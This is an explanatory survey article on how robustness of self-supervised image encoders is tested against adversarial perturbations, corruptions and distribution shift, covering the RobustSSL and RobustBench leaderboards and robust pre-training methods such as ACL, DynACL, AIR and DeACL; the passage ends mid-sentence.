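# Robustness benchmarks for self-supervised image encoders: how adversarial, corruption and distribution-shift tests are run and turned into rankings

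## What it means to score an image encoder for robustness

An image encoder is a neural network that turns a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding, usually a few hundred to a few thousand numbers long. ResNet-50, a convolutional network with about 23 million parameters that is a standard baseline in the field, returns 2,048 numbers per image. ViT-S/16, a small vision transformer that cuts the image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, returns 384. Classifying a photograph as a cat or a dog requires a second, much smaller model, called the head, which is trained to map embeddings to labels. The head is often a single linear layer that computes a weighted sum of the embedding's numbers for each class and predicts the class with the largest sum.

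Training an encoder takes a lot of compute and training a linear head takes little, so a few laboratories publish encoders and everyone else attaches heads to them, one for each labelled task (a downstream task) they care about. In *DINOv3*, for example, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) trained an encoder with 7 billion parameters and used it unchanged for object detection, segmentation (assigning every pixel to a class) and other tasks. A weakness in a popular encoder can therefore reappear in every system built on it. Robustness benchmarks try to measure such weaknesses. Robustness here means how much of a system's accuracy remains when somebody tampers with the images, when the images are in poor condition, or when they come from a different source than the training images.

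### Learning from images without labels

In self-supervised learning, a program creates a training task from the images themselves, so nobody has to label them. Balestriero, Ibrahim and colleagues (2023) call this a pretext task in *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning*. The answers to the task don't matter, but a network that learns to do it well produces embeddings that suit many other tasks. Many pretext tasks train the network to give similar embeddings to two altered copies of the same photograph. A network trained only to do this can succeed by giving every photograph the same embedding, which makes the embeddings useless. Researchers call this collapse, and the families of methods differ largely in how they prevent it.

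Contrastive methods keep the network from giving every image the same output by training it to tell different images apart. SimCLR, introduced by Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, randomly crops, recolours and blurs each image twice. It trains the network to produce similar outputs for the two resulting versions and to separate them from versions of every other image in the batch. The largest batch, of 8,192 images, supplies 16,382 versions of other images for each pair.

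Self-distillation trains an encoder without comparing each image to others. DINO, from *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021), trains a "student" network to match the output of a "teacher" network on a different crop of the same image. The teacher has the same architecture, and its weights are a slow running average of the student's. Centring and sharpening the teacher's output prevents collapse.

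Masked-image modelling trains an encoder through reconstruction instead of agreement. In *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, He, Chen and colleagues (2021) hide about three quarters of an image and train an encoder and a small decoder to fill in the missing pixels. An encoder that gave every image the same embedding would fail at this.

*From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) still sorts the field roughly this way, though some of the best-known encoders combine training methods. DINOv2, the successor to DINO, adds a masked-patch objective to self-distillation. Balestriero and colleagues include another family, with Barlow Twins and VICReg among its members, that controls the statistics of the embedding, for instance by keeping its numbers varied and uncorrelated. An encoder's training method can bias a robustness test. SimCLR's objective favours encoders that give a sharp photograph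 and its blurred copy the same embedding, and blur is also one of the standard corruptions. Masked autoencoding does not pair images in this way.

### Attacked, damaged and unfamiliar images

An adversarial example is an image that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. In the best-known case, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, added a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda. The pattern was no stronger than the smallest brightness step of an 8-bit image, and the two pictures look the same to a person. GoogLeNet, an image classifier, labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence. It labelled the altered copy "gibbon" with 99.3%, according to the radiology overview *Convolutional neural networks*, which reprints the figure. Adversarial images can still fool a classifier after they are printed.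 OpenAI describes a printed adversarial image of a washer that a classifier labelled a safe when given a smartphone photograph of the print.

Goodfellow and colleagues attribute the effect to many small changes adding up. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and sums the results. If an attacker shifts every input by ε, the maximum allowed, in the direction of its weight's sign, the output moves by ε·m·n, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average absolute weight. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, so with ε at 8/255 of the brightness range, a common choice, the output moves by about 4,700 times m. Random noise of the same strength mostly cancels out, typically moving the output by only about 12 times m if all the weights are equally large. An adversarial test means little unless its authors state ε, which is called the perturbation budget.

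Unlike adversarial perturbations, corruptions are not designed to defeat a particular classifier. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built the ImageNet-C suite from corruptions such as computer-generated fog and JPEG compression heavy enough to leave visible artefacts. Each image gets its own fog, but the fog is not tailored to the classifier being tested. Hendrycks and Dietterich describe corruption robustness as the expected accuracy over a range of corruptions that a system might plausibly meet, and adversarial robustness as the accuracy that remains under the worst small change within the budget.

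Tests of natural shift use unaltered images from a different source than the training images. For *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, Wang, Lipton and colleagues (2019) searched Google Images for black-and-white sketches of each of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, the photograph collection on which many image classifiers train. They removed wrong results by hand and flipped or rotated some sketches where they had too few, to reach 50 per class. AlexNet, an older classifier, labelled one sketched stethoscope a hook, and Wang and colleagues suspect that it relied on the curve. It labelled 12% of the sketches correctly, compared with 56.5% of ordinary ImageNet photographs, based on the 43.5% error rate that Hendrycks and Dietterich report.

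The scores follow from the tests:

- Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the system labels correctly.
- Robust accuracy is the share that it labels correctly after a stated attack, with a stated budget, has altered them. An attack is a search and may miss a change that would have worked, so the figure is an upper limit on what would survive the worst possible change.
- Corruption accuracy is the mean accuracy over the corruption types and strengths in the suite.

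For natural shifts there is no special term. People report accuracy on the set in question, such as the sketches, and name the set.

### Why an encoder has no score of its own

All of these are accuracies, and an encoder alone has no accuracy because it doesn't output labels. Each robustness score therefore applies to a combination of an encoder, a head, a dataset and an attack. In tests without an attack, a particular set of corruptions or unfamiliar pictures takes its place.

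The same encoder can get very different robustness scores with different heads, as an invented example shows. Suppose an encoder returns two numbers for each photograph of a cat or a dog. The first is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, but it has the wrong sign for 5 photographs out of 100, and no attack within the budget can shift it by more than 0.5. The second is +3 for every cat and −3 for every dog, but an attack within the budget can shift it by 4. A head that classifies by the sign of the second number has a standard accuracy of 100% and a robust accuracy of 0%, since a shift of 4 turns +3 into −1 and −3 into +1. A head that classifies by the sign of the first number scores 95% on both.

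A head trained on ordinary images would tend to give more weight to the second number, because it separates cats from dogs perfectly and by a wide margin. A head trained on adversarial images would give more weight to the first number. Another invented encoder has a robust accuracy of 60% with either kind of head. It ranks above this encoder, 60% to 0%, if the organisers train heads on ordinary images, but below it, 60% to 95%, if they train them on adversarial images.

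The ranking of real encoders can also depend on the classifier, even without an attack. Caron and colleagues report accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs for a linear head and for a nearest-neighbour rule, in which the training images with the closest embeddings vote on the label (20 neighbours usually worked best). With the linear head, the self-supervised method OBoW scores 73.8% and Barlow Twins scores 73.2%. With the nearest-neighbour rule, OBoW scores 61.9% and Barlow Twins scores 66.0%. Both encoders use the ResNet-50 architecture. Caron and colleagues also found that the accuracy of linear heads varied a good deal when they changed only the learning rate.

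An encoder's robustness score can depend heavily on the attack used. In *Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks* (2024), Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues further trained a DINO encoder with DeACL, a method that teaches an encoder to keep its embeddings steady under attack. With a linear head for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, the system's accuracy on unattacked images was 91%. An embedding attack, which pushes the encoder's output as far as possible from its starting point and ignores the head and the labels, reduced accuracy to 73%. That result alone would suggest a fairly robust encoder, but projected gradient descent (PGD), which increases the complete system's error step by step, reduced accuracy to 2% with the same number of steps and the same limit on changes to the image.

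The score also depends on the dataset. The same encoder kept 23% accuracy under PGD when given a new linear head for STL-10, whose images come from ImageNet. Kowalczuk and colleagues reasonably assume that the difference arises because the robust training also used ImageNet images.

Robustness can also be measured without a head, by how far an attack moves the embedding. ICLR Blogposts' *Towards Robust Foundation Models* describes a label-free measure of this kind, which helps to pick out useful training images. Ranking encoders this way would be flawed, because a collapsed encoder, which gives every image the same embedding, would come first. Even among working encoders, the scale is arbitrary. Dividing all of an encoder's outputs by ten shrinks every Euclidean distance tenfold, and a linear head can compensate by multiplying its weights by ten.

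### From corruption suites to tests of public encoders

ImageNet-C and ImageNet-Sketch both date from 2019 and were designed to test complete classifiers, not encoders that still need a classification head. Self-supervised encoders became competitive with supervised ones in 2020, when a linear head on SimCLR embeddings reached 76.5% accuracy on ImageNet, matching a ResNet-50 trained with labels.

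Also in 2020, Chen, Liu and colleagues added adversarial training to self-supervised pre-training in *Adversarial Robustness*, and they claimed to be the first to do so. On CIFAR-10, they reported a 3.83% gain in robust accuracy over standard end-to-end adversarial training. Adversarial contrastive learning, from the same year, attacks the pretext task. It alters two copies of an image, within the budget, to push their embeddings apart, then trains the encoder to bring them back together. It needs no labels at any stage. Measurement became more uniform at the same time with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust classifiers.

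Adversarial contrastive learning was slow. ICLR Blogposts estimated that one run on the full ImageNet training set, about 1.28 million images, takes roughly 650 hours on RTX A5000 graphics processors, which helps explain why so much of the work used CIFAR-sized images. By 2023 researchers had found a way to train on a well-chosen subset instead, and robust self-supervised encoders had their own leaderboard, RobustSSL.

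From 2024, researchers also tested encoders that developers download for everyday use. Kowalczuk and colleagues included DINOv2, which was trained on 142 million images, and tested segmentation and depth estimation as well as classification. In *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025), Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy compared seven self-supervised encoders with one trained on labels. The self-supervised encoders were generally more robust on ImageNet, although three of them (DINO, SwAV and SimCLR) kept slightly less accuracy under attack, on average, than the supervised one. The advantage narrowed considerably when the researchers fine-tuned the encoders along with the heads, and it was also smaller in segmentation and detection.

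Work from 2026 starts with an existing public encoder and looks for defences to put around it. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) combines several different encoders to defend against attackers who can fool a system without knowing its downstream task. *Dithering Defense* (2026) covers DINOv2 on classification, segmentation, depth estimation and image retrieval, as well as PaliGemma, a model that answers questions about pictures. PaliGemma keeps its image encoder frozen, so adversarial training would mean retraining the whole system.

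Encoders have grown much larger than the ones used in these adversarial tests. DINOv3 has 7 billion parameters, while the largest encoder that Kowalczuk and colleagues attacked was a ViT-B, which has about 85 million. *Dithering Defense* mainly tests the smaller ViT-S version of DINOv2.

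## How the shared leaderboards are organised

Two public leaderboards are relevant to encoder robustness. RobustSSL Benchmark ranks methods of pre-training encoders by testing classifiers built on them. RobustBench, which is older, ranks finished classifiers built on any kind of network. Much of the evidence about popular encoders is instead in papers that compare a set of encoders once and whose tables aren't updated afterwards.

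### RobustSSL Benchmark

Xilie Xu, then a doctoral student at the National University of Singapore, announced the RobustSSL leaderboard in October 2023. *Introduction to Robust Self-Supervised Learning (RobustSSL) Benchmark* describes its focus as transferability, meaning how much of the robustness an encoder gains in pre-training carries over to a downstream task. The entries are pre-training methods, such as adversarial contrastive learning.

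The results fill nine tables, one for each combination of three downstream datasets and three training modes. Depending on the mode, the tester trains the head alone on ordinary images, the head alone on adversarial images, or the encoder and head together on adversarial images. Each row lists a rank, a paper, its venue, robust accuracy under the standard version of AutoAttack, corruption accuracy averaged over five severity levels, and standard accuracy. The tables for one of the datasets have no corruption column, so a method that appears in every table has 24 accuracy scores and nine ranks. The site doesn't combine these into an overall ranking, which seems wise because changing the head can easily reverse the order of two encoders.

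The tables have no column for the encoder's architecture, its pre-training images or the date of the entry. The site's definition of robust accuracy specifies the attack but not the perturbation budget. Readers have to find these details in the papers or the code before they can fairly compare two neighbouring rows.

The code and a collection of pre-trained encoders are on GitHub. Someone who downloads an encoder can skip pre-training, the slow part, and repeat only the fine-tuning and the tests. In seminar slides from November 2023, Xu put adversarial contrastive learning on the whole of CIFAR-10 at about 43 hours. The tutorial in ICLR Blogposts includes commands for fine-tuning and testing a ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, pre-trained on CIFAR-10 and transferred to CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. One command runs all three training modes, with options for AutoAttack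 and the corruption tests, and writes the results to a log file.

The introduction links to the code but gives no procedure for submitting a new method to the leaderboard, no conditions of entry and no rule for revising a score.

### A board run by the authors of its leading method

Xu is also an author of AIR, a method that adds a term to the training objective of adversarial contrastive learning. According to his publication list, he and Jingfeng Zhang contributed equally to it. A conference accepted the AIR paper in September 2023, a month before the board opened. By 28 November, Xu's slides had the heading "AIR ranks First in RobustSSL Benchmark", and he and Zhang repeated the claim in ICLR Blogposts the following year. They include a screenshot but don't specify in the text which of the nine tables they mean. Xu, Zhang and Mohan Kankanhalli also wrote AutoLoRa, one of the two fine-tuning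 procedures the board offers.

None of this makes the ranking wrong. AIR was new and built directly on earlier methods, so it could be expected to beat them in tests that its own authors ran. The worry is about tuning, because the board's plain fine-tuning procedure requires someone to choose the learning rate, batch size and other settings for each encoder. Authors know which settings suit their own method and have less reason to search for the best ones for a rival's. AutoLoRa removes some of that freedom by choosing the settings automatically. Open code and downloadable encoders also help, but only if someone reruns the comparison with their own settings.

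RobustBench has a milder version of the same conflict. Several of its organisers have methods on the leaderboard, including Maksym Andriushchenko, Vikash Sehwag and Edoardo Debenedetti. In the September 2025 model list, their best first-authored entries in the main CIFAR-10 table ranked 73rd, 22nd and 43rd respectively, and none of their first-authored entries led any table.

The RobustSSL leaderboard's upkeep looks fragile because its code is in Xu's personal GitHub account, GodXuxilie, and Xu finished his doctorate in July 2025 and joined a quantitative finance firm in August. He may continue to maintain it. AIR's first place is a result from 2023 and early 2024, and citations of it should include that date.

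### RobustBench

RobustBench aims to put all adversarial defences through the same test. When it was introduced, more than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples had appeared, but it was still unclear which defences worked and which had only been tested against weak attacks. The leaderboard grew out of an earlier one for AutoAttack and still uses AutoAttack as its default evaluation.

The board covers two kinds of adversarial attack, plus common corruptions, which involve no attacker. Under the ℓ∞ threat model, the attacker may change every pixel value by up to 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, or 4/255 for ImageNet, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The ℓ2 threat model, used only for CIFAR-10, limits the Euclidean length of the whole change (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) to 0.5 on the same scale. An attacker could reach that limit by changing all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10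 image by about 2.3/255 each, or by changing a single value by half the brightness range.

The table shows the highest-ranked downloadable models on the leaderboard as of September 2025. The full leaderboard also includes a few models that their authors keep private.

| Images | Test | Leading architecture | Year of paper | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
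| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | WideResNet-70-16 | 2023 | 95.54% | 84.97% |
| CIFAR-10 | Corruptions | WideResNet-18-2 | 2021 | 96.56% | 92.78% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | 2023 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| CIFAR-100 | Corruptions | WideResNet-18-2 | 2021 | 79.93% | 71.08% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | Swin-L | 2023 | 78.62% | 59.68% |
| ImageNet | Corruptions | DeiT-B | 2022 | 81.38% | 67.55% |

For comparison, a WideResNet-28-10 with no defence has a standard accuracy of 94.78% on CIFAR-10 and a robust accuracy of 0.00% under either attack.

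Some tables are more current than others. In an early-2022 copy of the list by Croce and colleagues, the top ℓ∞ model on CIFAR-10 scored 66.56%. By September 2025 it was eleventh. The corruption tables had no paper later than 2022, so their leaders are the best entries submitted by then. The repository had last changed on 31 March 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms' *RobustBench* record from that September.

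Some gaps between models are also tiny. On ImageNet, the top two models' scores under attack differ by 0.12 percentage points. That is six images if the scores come from 5,000 images, the number in the board's example command.

### Conditions of entry

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues) accepts only classifiers that meet three conditions. The classifier's output must in general respond to small changes in the image, so that its gradient is not zero. The classifier must always give the same output for the same image, and it may not run an optimisation loop while classifying.

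The conditions exist because attacks such as PGD use the gradient to determine how to change each pixel. A zero gradient gives the attack no direction to follow, a random output changes the direction from one step to the next, and an optimisation loop inside the classifier can make the gradient slow to compute or inaccurate. In all three cases, an attack can fail even though a damaging change exists, which makes the classifier look more robust than it is. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that some defences work despite breaking the conditions, namely those with provable guarantees, so the rules also exclude some classifiers that are robust.

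In exchange, the scores are comparable. Another site, robust-ml.org, focuses on adaptive evaluations, in which a researcher studies one defence and designs an attack for it. Croce and colleagues consider these very useful but slow and inherently impossible to standardise. They expect a fixed set of attacks to give an accurate estimate of robustness for most classifiers that meet the conditions.

Entrants run the leaderboard's own evaluation function on their model. The example in the instructions uses 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The function saves a file with the standard accuracy and the accuracy under AutoAttack, and entrants add the remaining details and submit the model through a form on GitHub. They can also send the weights privately by email, in which case the model goes on the leaderboard but not into the public collection. Outsiders cannot attack a private model themselves, so it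 is worth checking whether a model is public before relying on its entry.

### When a score falls

The board's records include cases in which a better attack lowered a model's robust accuracy. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Leslie Rice, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter reported a robust accuracy of 58% for a CIFAR-10 classifier. Croce and colleagues list it at 53.42% under AutoAttack. That score puts the model 62nd in the September 2025 list, where 58% would have put it 39th.

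AutoAttack can also overestimate robustness. Because it is fixed and public, people can, deliberately or not, adjust a defence until AutoAttack no longer breaks it. Croce and colleagues call this overadaptation and invite adaptive evaluations to counter it, especially when AutoAttack flags a result as suspicious. Anyone who gets a lower accuracy with another attack can submit the result through a separate form, and the board will show the lower figure.

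In the copy of the leaderboard in Nicholas Carlini's *Initial Query*, adding a further attack to AutoAttack lowered the scores of two large WideResNets only slightly, from 65.88% to 65.87% and from 64.64% to 64.58%. These small drops support the organisers' reliance on AutoAttack.

A 2021 entry added a neural ODE block, which computes its output by solving a differential equation, to an existing robust classifier. Its score of 64.20% comes from AutoAttack combined with a transfer attack, in which the attacker prepares images against one model and tries them on another. Transfer attacks are useful against defences that hide their gradients, because the attacker can use gradients from a model that doesn't hide them. Without the new block, the existing classifier scores 66.56%. The addition raised standard accuracy from 92.23% to 93.73% but, on the leaderboard's best evidence, made the classifier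 slightly less robust.

These corrections depend on volunteers, so a model may score highly only because no one has yet made a serious attempt to break it.

Mistakes in the board's own code can change the order too. ImageNet-C pictures are already 224 pixels wide and high, but until May 2022 the evaluation enlarged them to 256 and then kept only the central 224, which removed about 23% of each picture. Correcting this swapped the first and second entries in the ImageNet corruption table. A public bug report discusses the problem, and open evaluation code makes this sort of scrutiny easier.

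### Why a board of classifiers cannot rank encoders

RobustBench's evaluation function needs a model that outputs classes, so a submitted model already has a classification head. Its developers have usually also trained the whole network on labels for the benchmark's dataset. The score reflects the encoder, the head and the training together, and the encoder's contribution is unknown.

Training data can affect a model's score more than its pre-training method does. One 2020 paper has two entries in the CIFAR-10 table with the same WideResNet-70-16 architecture. The model trained with extra data has a robust accuracy of 65.87%, compared with 57.14% for the one trained without it. Model size also affects the score. A 2023 method scores 70.69% with a WideResNet-70-16 and 67.31% with the smaller WideResNet-28-10. The leaderboard appendix of *RobustBench* (2020) lists each model's architecture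 and whether it used additional data. Readers can use these details to choose fairer comparisons, but the scores still measure classifiers rather than the encoders alone.

The board includes self-supervised methods. A 2020 method by Chen, Liu and colleagues, which adds adversarial training to self-supervised pre-training, ranked 67th of 76 on the September 2025 CIFAR-10 list, with a score of 51.56%. Its entry is an ensemble of three ResNet-50s, and most of the models above it are WideResNets from later years, so the low rank is weak evidence against the pre-training. MIMIR, which leads the ImageNet ranking for performance under attack, uses masked-image modelling, but the runner-up has the same Swin-L architecture and almost the same score.

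One could remove the heads from the downloadable classifiers and train new heads on other datasets. That would measure the encoders, but it would be a different benchmark, much closer to RobustSSL.

### One-off comparisons

Comparative papers can address questions that neither leaderboard covers. For instance, both leaderboards test only classification, while the studies by Kowalczuk, Çağatan and their colleagues also cover tasks such as segmentation.

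Çağatan and colleagues also tested whether encoders that are fragile on ImageNet are fragile elsewhere, a question close to the one RobustSSL was built to address. They took ResNet-based encoders, trained linear heads on other datasets and measured the share of accuracy that each system lost under attack. The rank correlation between these losses and those on ImageNet, which is 1 when two orders are identical, was between 0.79 and 0.93 depending on the attack. MoCo v3, a contrastive encoder, held up comparatively well in both settings. Under attacks computed separately for each image, it lost 54% of its accuracy on ImageNet and 56% on the other datasets. With a single pattern added to every image, it lost 36% and 43%.

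This is encouraging for anyone who can test only on ImageNet, at least with frozen encoders and linear heads, but less so for someone who needs the exact order. If one of eight encoders moves three places and the three it passes each shift by one, the rank correlation is still 0.86.

The tables in such papers are not updated after publication. No one is responsible for adding new encoders, and there is no form for reporting a stronger attack. A later paper may report a lower robust accuracy for the same encoder, but the first paper will still show the old number. Comparing results across papers is also risky, because each group picks its own encoders, heads and attack settings.

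## Choosing the encoders and keeping the comparison fair

Comparisons of encoder robustness draw on two groups of encoders. Researchers trained the first group to resist adversarial attacks. Most of these encoders are small, usually a ResNet-18 with about 11 million parameters, trained on the 32-by-32-pixel photographs of CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. The second group consists of ordinary encoders that developers download, such as DINOv2 and DINOv3. These are mostly larger, learned from far more images and had no adversarial training.

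A ranking that mixes the groups mostly shows which encoders had adversarial training. In *Efficient Adversarial Contrastive Learning via Robustness-Aware Coreset Selection*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained copies of a WideResNet-28-10 on ImageNet photographs shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, then attached linear heads for CIFAR-10. The copy trained with ordinary contrastive learning reached 84.36% standard accuracy and 0.01% robust accuracy. The copy that also learned from attacked images reached 70.02% and 22.45%. Ranking encoders within each group is more useful, as is comparing a robust version of a public encoder with the original.

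### From contrastive to adversarial contrastive learning

Most robust pre-training methods build on SimCLR's contrastive loss. For two altered copies of one photograph, i and j, the loss in one direction is

loss(i, j) = −log [ exp(sim(zᵢ, zⱼ)/t) / Σₖ exp(sim(zᵢ, zₖ)/t) ]

Here z is the network's output for a copy, sim is the cosine similarity (between −1 and 1), and t is a constant called the temperature. The sum runs over every copy in the batch except i. The full loss adds the same expression with i and j swapped. During training, z comes from a small extra network on top of the encoder, called the projection head. The developers discard the projection head after training.

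A batch of 512 photographs gives 1,024 copies, so the sum has 1,023 terms. If the encoder has collapsed, every similarity is 1 and the loss is log 1,023, or 6.93. If matching copies have a similarity of 1 and all other pairs have a similarity of 0, the loss at t = 0.5 is 4.94. Lowering the loss therefore moves the encoder away from collapse.

In 2020 Jiang, Chen and colleagues, in *Robust Pre-Training by Adversarial Contrastive Learning*, added attacks to this procedure. Their method, adversarial contrastive learning (ACL), runs five steps of PGD on the two altered copies to raise the contrastive loss, then updates the encoder to lower the loss on the attacked pair and on the ordinary pair together:

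ACL loss = (1 + ω) · loss(attacked pair) + (1 − ω) · loss(ordinary pair)

In ACL, ω is 0, so the pairs count equally. Jiang and colleagues also tried using only the attacked pair, and pairing one attacked copy with one ordinary copy. Using both pairs worked best.

The network uses the same weights for both pairs, except in its batch-normalisation layers, which rescale the values inside the network to a standard range. Attacked and ordinary images produce different statistics in these layers, so ACL keeps a separate set of normalisation parameters for each. Jiang and colleagues test the encoder with the set for attacked images because it gives higher robustness, and loading the other set would mean testing a different encoder.

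RoCL, another method from 2020, attacks one copy and trains the encoder to match it with both ordinary copies. *When Does Contrastive Learning Preserve Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Finetuning?* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2021) introduced AdvCL, which attacks the original photograph instead of a cropped and recoloured copy. AdvCL also adds a version of the photograph that keeps only the fine detail, and a classification task. To make the labels for this task, a program clusters the embeddings from another pre-trained encoder and labels each image by its cluster.

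Of the choices about which images to use, attacking the original photograph raised accuracy under attack the most. Accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 was 42.48% with two attacked, altered copies and 50.19% with an attacked original and two unattacked copies. Adding the fine-detail version raised it by only another 0.26 points.

### Why strong augmentation gets in the way

Luo, Wang and Wang (2023), in *Rethinking the Effect of Data Augmentation in Adversarial Contrastive Learning*, explain why altered copies of images cause problems. Contrastive learning needs aggressive changes, including crops that keep as little as a tenth of the photograph. On CIFAR-10, the statistical distance between training and test images is about six times as large with these changes as with the mild shifts and flips common in supervised adversarial training. Some crops from different classes are identical, either entirely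 black or entirely white, so no encoder can tell them apart.

Milder image augmentation makes the encoder more robust but less accurate on ordinary images. Halving the augmentation strength raised the robust accuracy of adversarial contrastive learning (ACL) from 37.62% to 41.79%, still below the 46.23% of plain supervised adversarial training.

Their method, DynACL, starts with strong changes and weakens them on a schedule:

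s(t) = 1 − ⌊t/K⌋ · K/T

The strength s depends on the current epoch t, the total number of epochs T, and the interval K between reductions. An epoch is one pass through the training images. The brackets mean rounding down. With K = 50 and T = 1,000, strength starts at 1 and falls by 0.05 every 50 epochs, ending at 0.05. The smallest permitted crop grows from 10% of the photograph to 95.5%.

DynACL also changes the weights in the ACL loss by setting ω to ⅔ · (1 − s). The attacked pair's weight rises from 1 to about 1.63, and the ordinary pair's falls from 1 to about 0.37. Robust accuracy reached 45.04%.

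DynACL++ adds a short post-processing stage to DynACL. It clusters the encoder's embeddings and uses the cluster assignments as labels, as in AdvCL. It then trains a linear head on these labels with ordinary images, before training the head and encoder together on adversarial images for about 25 epochs. The extra stage needs no human labels and raised robust accuracy to 46.46%.

AIR, the method that led the RobustSSL leaderboard in 2023, adds a penalty to either ACL or DynACL. In *Enhancing Adversarial Contrastive Learning via Adversarial Invariant Regularization* (2023), Xu, Zhang and colleagues argue that cropping and recolouring change a photograph's style but not its content, so the choice of alteration should not affect how the encoder relates a photograph to its attacked copy. For alteration i, they measure the similarity between the original photograph and the attacked copy, and between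 the attacked copy and the same copy before the attack. They convert each similarity into a share of the total over the batch and multiply the two shares to get qᵢ. The penalty compares the result with that for alteration j:

AIR penalty = Σ qᵢ · log(qᵢ / qⱼ)

The sum runs over the photographs in the batch, and the penalty is zero if the alterations give identical values. The training objective is the ACL loss plus half of this penalty and half of a simpler version that involves no attack. On CIFAR-10, with linear heads trained on ordinary images, AIR raised DynACL's standard accuracy from 75.39% to 78.08%, but its robust accuracy only from 45.05% to 45.17%.

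### Learning robustness from an ordinary encoder

DeACL separates the two kinds of learning. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Decoupled Adversarial Contrastive Learning for Self-supervised Adversarial Robustness*, first train an ordinary encoder with SimCLR for 1,000 epochs and freeze it. This encoder, f₁, acts as the teacher for a second encoder, f₂, which learns by minimising

DeACL loss = d(f₂(x), f₁(x)) + λ · d(f₂(x_adv), f₂(x))

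Here d is a distance based on cosine similarity, and λ is 2. The first term keeps the new encoder's embedding of an ordinary image x close to the teacher's. The second keeps the embedding steady when x is replaced by its attacked version, x_adv. Five steps of PGD create x_adv by pushing the new encoder's output away from the teacher's. Collapse is unlikely because the teacher supplies a different target for each image.

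The split lets the trainer use strong alterations in the first stage and mild ones in the second. When Zhang and colleagues used strong alterations throughout the second stage, robust accuracy fell from 45.31% to 6.93%.

Doing self-supervised learning and adversarial training one after the other also takes less time than doing them together. For illustration, if self-supervised learning takes 10 times as long as ordinary supervised training and adversarial training takes 7 times as long, doing them together takes about 70 times as long, while doing them in sequence takes about 17 times as long. Zhang and colleagues list measured times of 0.45 GPU-days for DeACL, which separates the two steps, and 2.65 for ACL and 12.60 for AdvCL, which combine them.

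DeACL can start from an existing encoder, so it also works with public ones. Kowalczuk and colleagues chose it partly because it needs no downstream task and takes far less compute than adversarial training from scratch. They used the same loss, again with a weight of 2 on the attack term.

### Newer methods and robust versions of DINO

In *Self-Supervised Adversarial Training via Diverse Augmented Queries and Self-Supervised Double Perturbation* (2024), Zhang, Tang and Cao bring strongly altered images back into DeACL's second stage. Their method, DAQ-SDP, gives the new encoder mildly and strongly altered images, each with and without an attack, and keeps separate normalisation parameters for each of the four kinds. Late in training, it also perturbs the encoder's weights in the direction that most increases the loss, so that the encoder learns to tolerate small changes to its weights.

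*3SAT* (Fang, He and colleagues, 2025) takes the opposite approach and attacks only unaltered photographs. It trains on the altered copies with an ordinary self-supervised loss and adds a second loss that pulls each original photograph and its attacked version together. These two images look so alike that the encoder collapses if the second loss has full weight from the start, so its weight rises gradually from 0 to 1. The method needs one attack per photograph instead of two, which roughly halves training time.

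Fang and colleagues report that 3SAT's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 16.19 points higher than DynACL with AIR's 50.60%, which implies 66.79% for a ResNet-18. The best supervised ResNet-18 they cite from RobustBench reaches 55.54%. Anyone adding 3SAT to a comparison should rerun the attacks on it, because a gain this large would heavily influence any ranking.

Robust versions of DINO and DINOv2 connect the small experimental encoders to the ones people use. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, made them with FARE, a fine-tuning method designed for CLIP, a family of encoders trained on images with captions. FARE minimises

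FARE loss = max ‖f_orig(x) − f(x + δ)‖²

The attacker chooses the change δ, within the budget, that moves the new encoder's embedding farthest from the original encoder's embedding of the clean image. Training then reduces that distance. Zhang and colleagues tried a similar single-term loss for DeACL and found it worse than their two-term version, but they tested a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, so the result may not carry over to DINO.

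Croce and colleagues tested the encoders on NIGHTS, a dataset of human judgments about which of two images looks more like a reference image. The original DINO agreed with people 90.2% of the time, but only 1.1% of the time when an attacker could change the reference image by up to 4/255. After fine-tuning for robustness, DINO's figures were 90.9% and 72.2%. DINOv2 also agreed with people more often after fine-tuning. By contrast, the same methods usually lower CLIP's accuracy at classifying ordinary images.

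### Why small datasets dominate

Each PGD step requires a forward and backward pass through the network, so five steps multiply the computation in every training update. Luo and colleagues needed 32.7 hours to train a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ACL using one RTX 3090 card, and 105 hours with AdvCL. Xu and colleagues estimated that ACL on the full ImageNet training set would take 650 hours on four cards, or about 2,600 GPU-hours. They considered this unmanageable and did not run it.

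Even that estimate is for photographs shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. A 224 by 224 photograph has 49 times as many pixels, and the computation in a convolutional network grows roughly in proportion.

Their alternative, robustness-aware coreset selection (RCS), trains on a small part of the dataset and chooses that part without labels. It measures how far attacks move the embeddings of a separate set of validation images, then looks for training images that would reduce this movement. Testing every possible subset is out of the question, so RCS works greedily:

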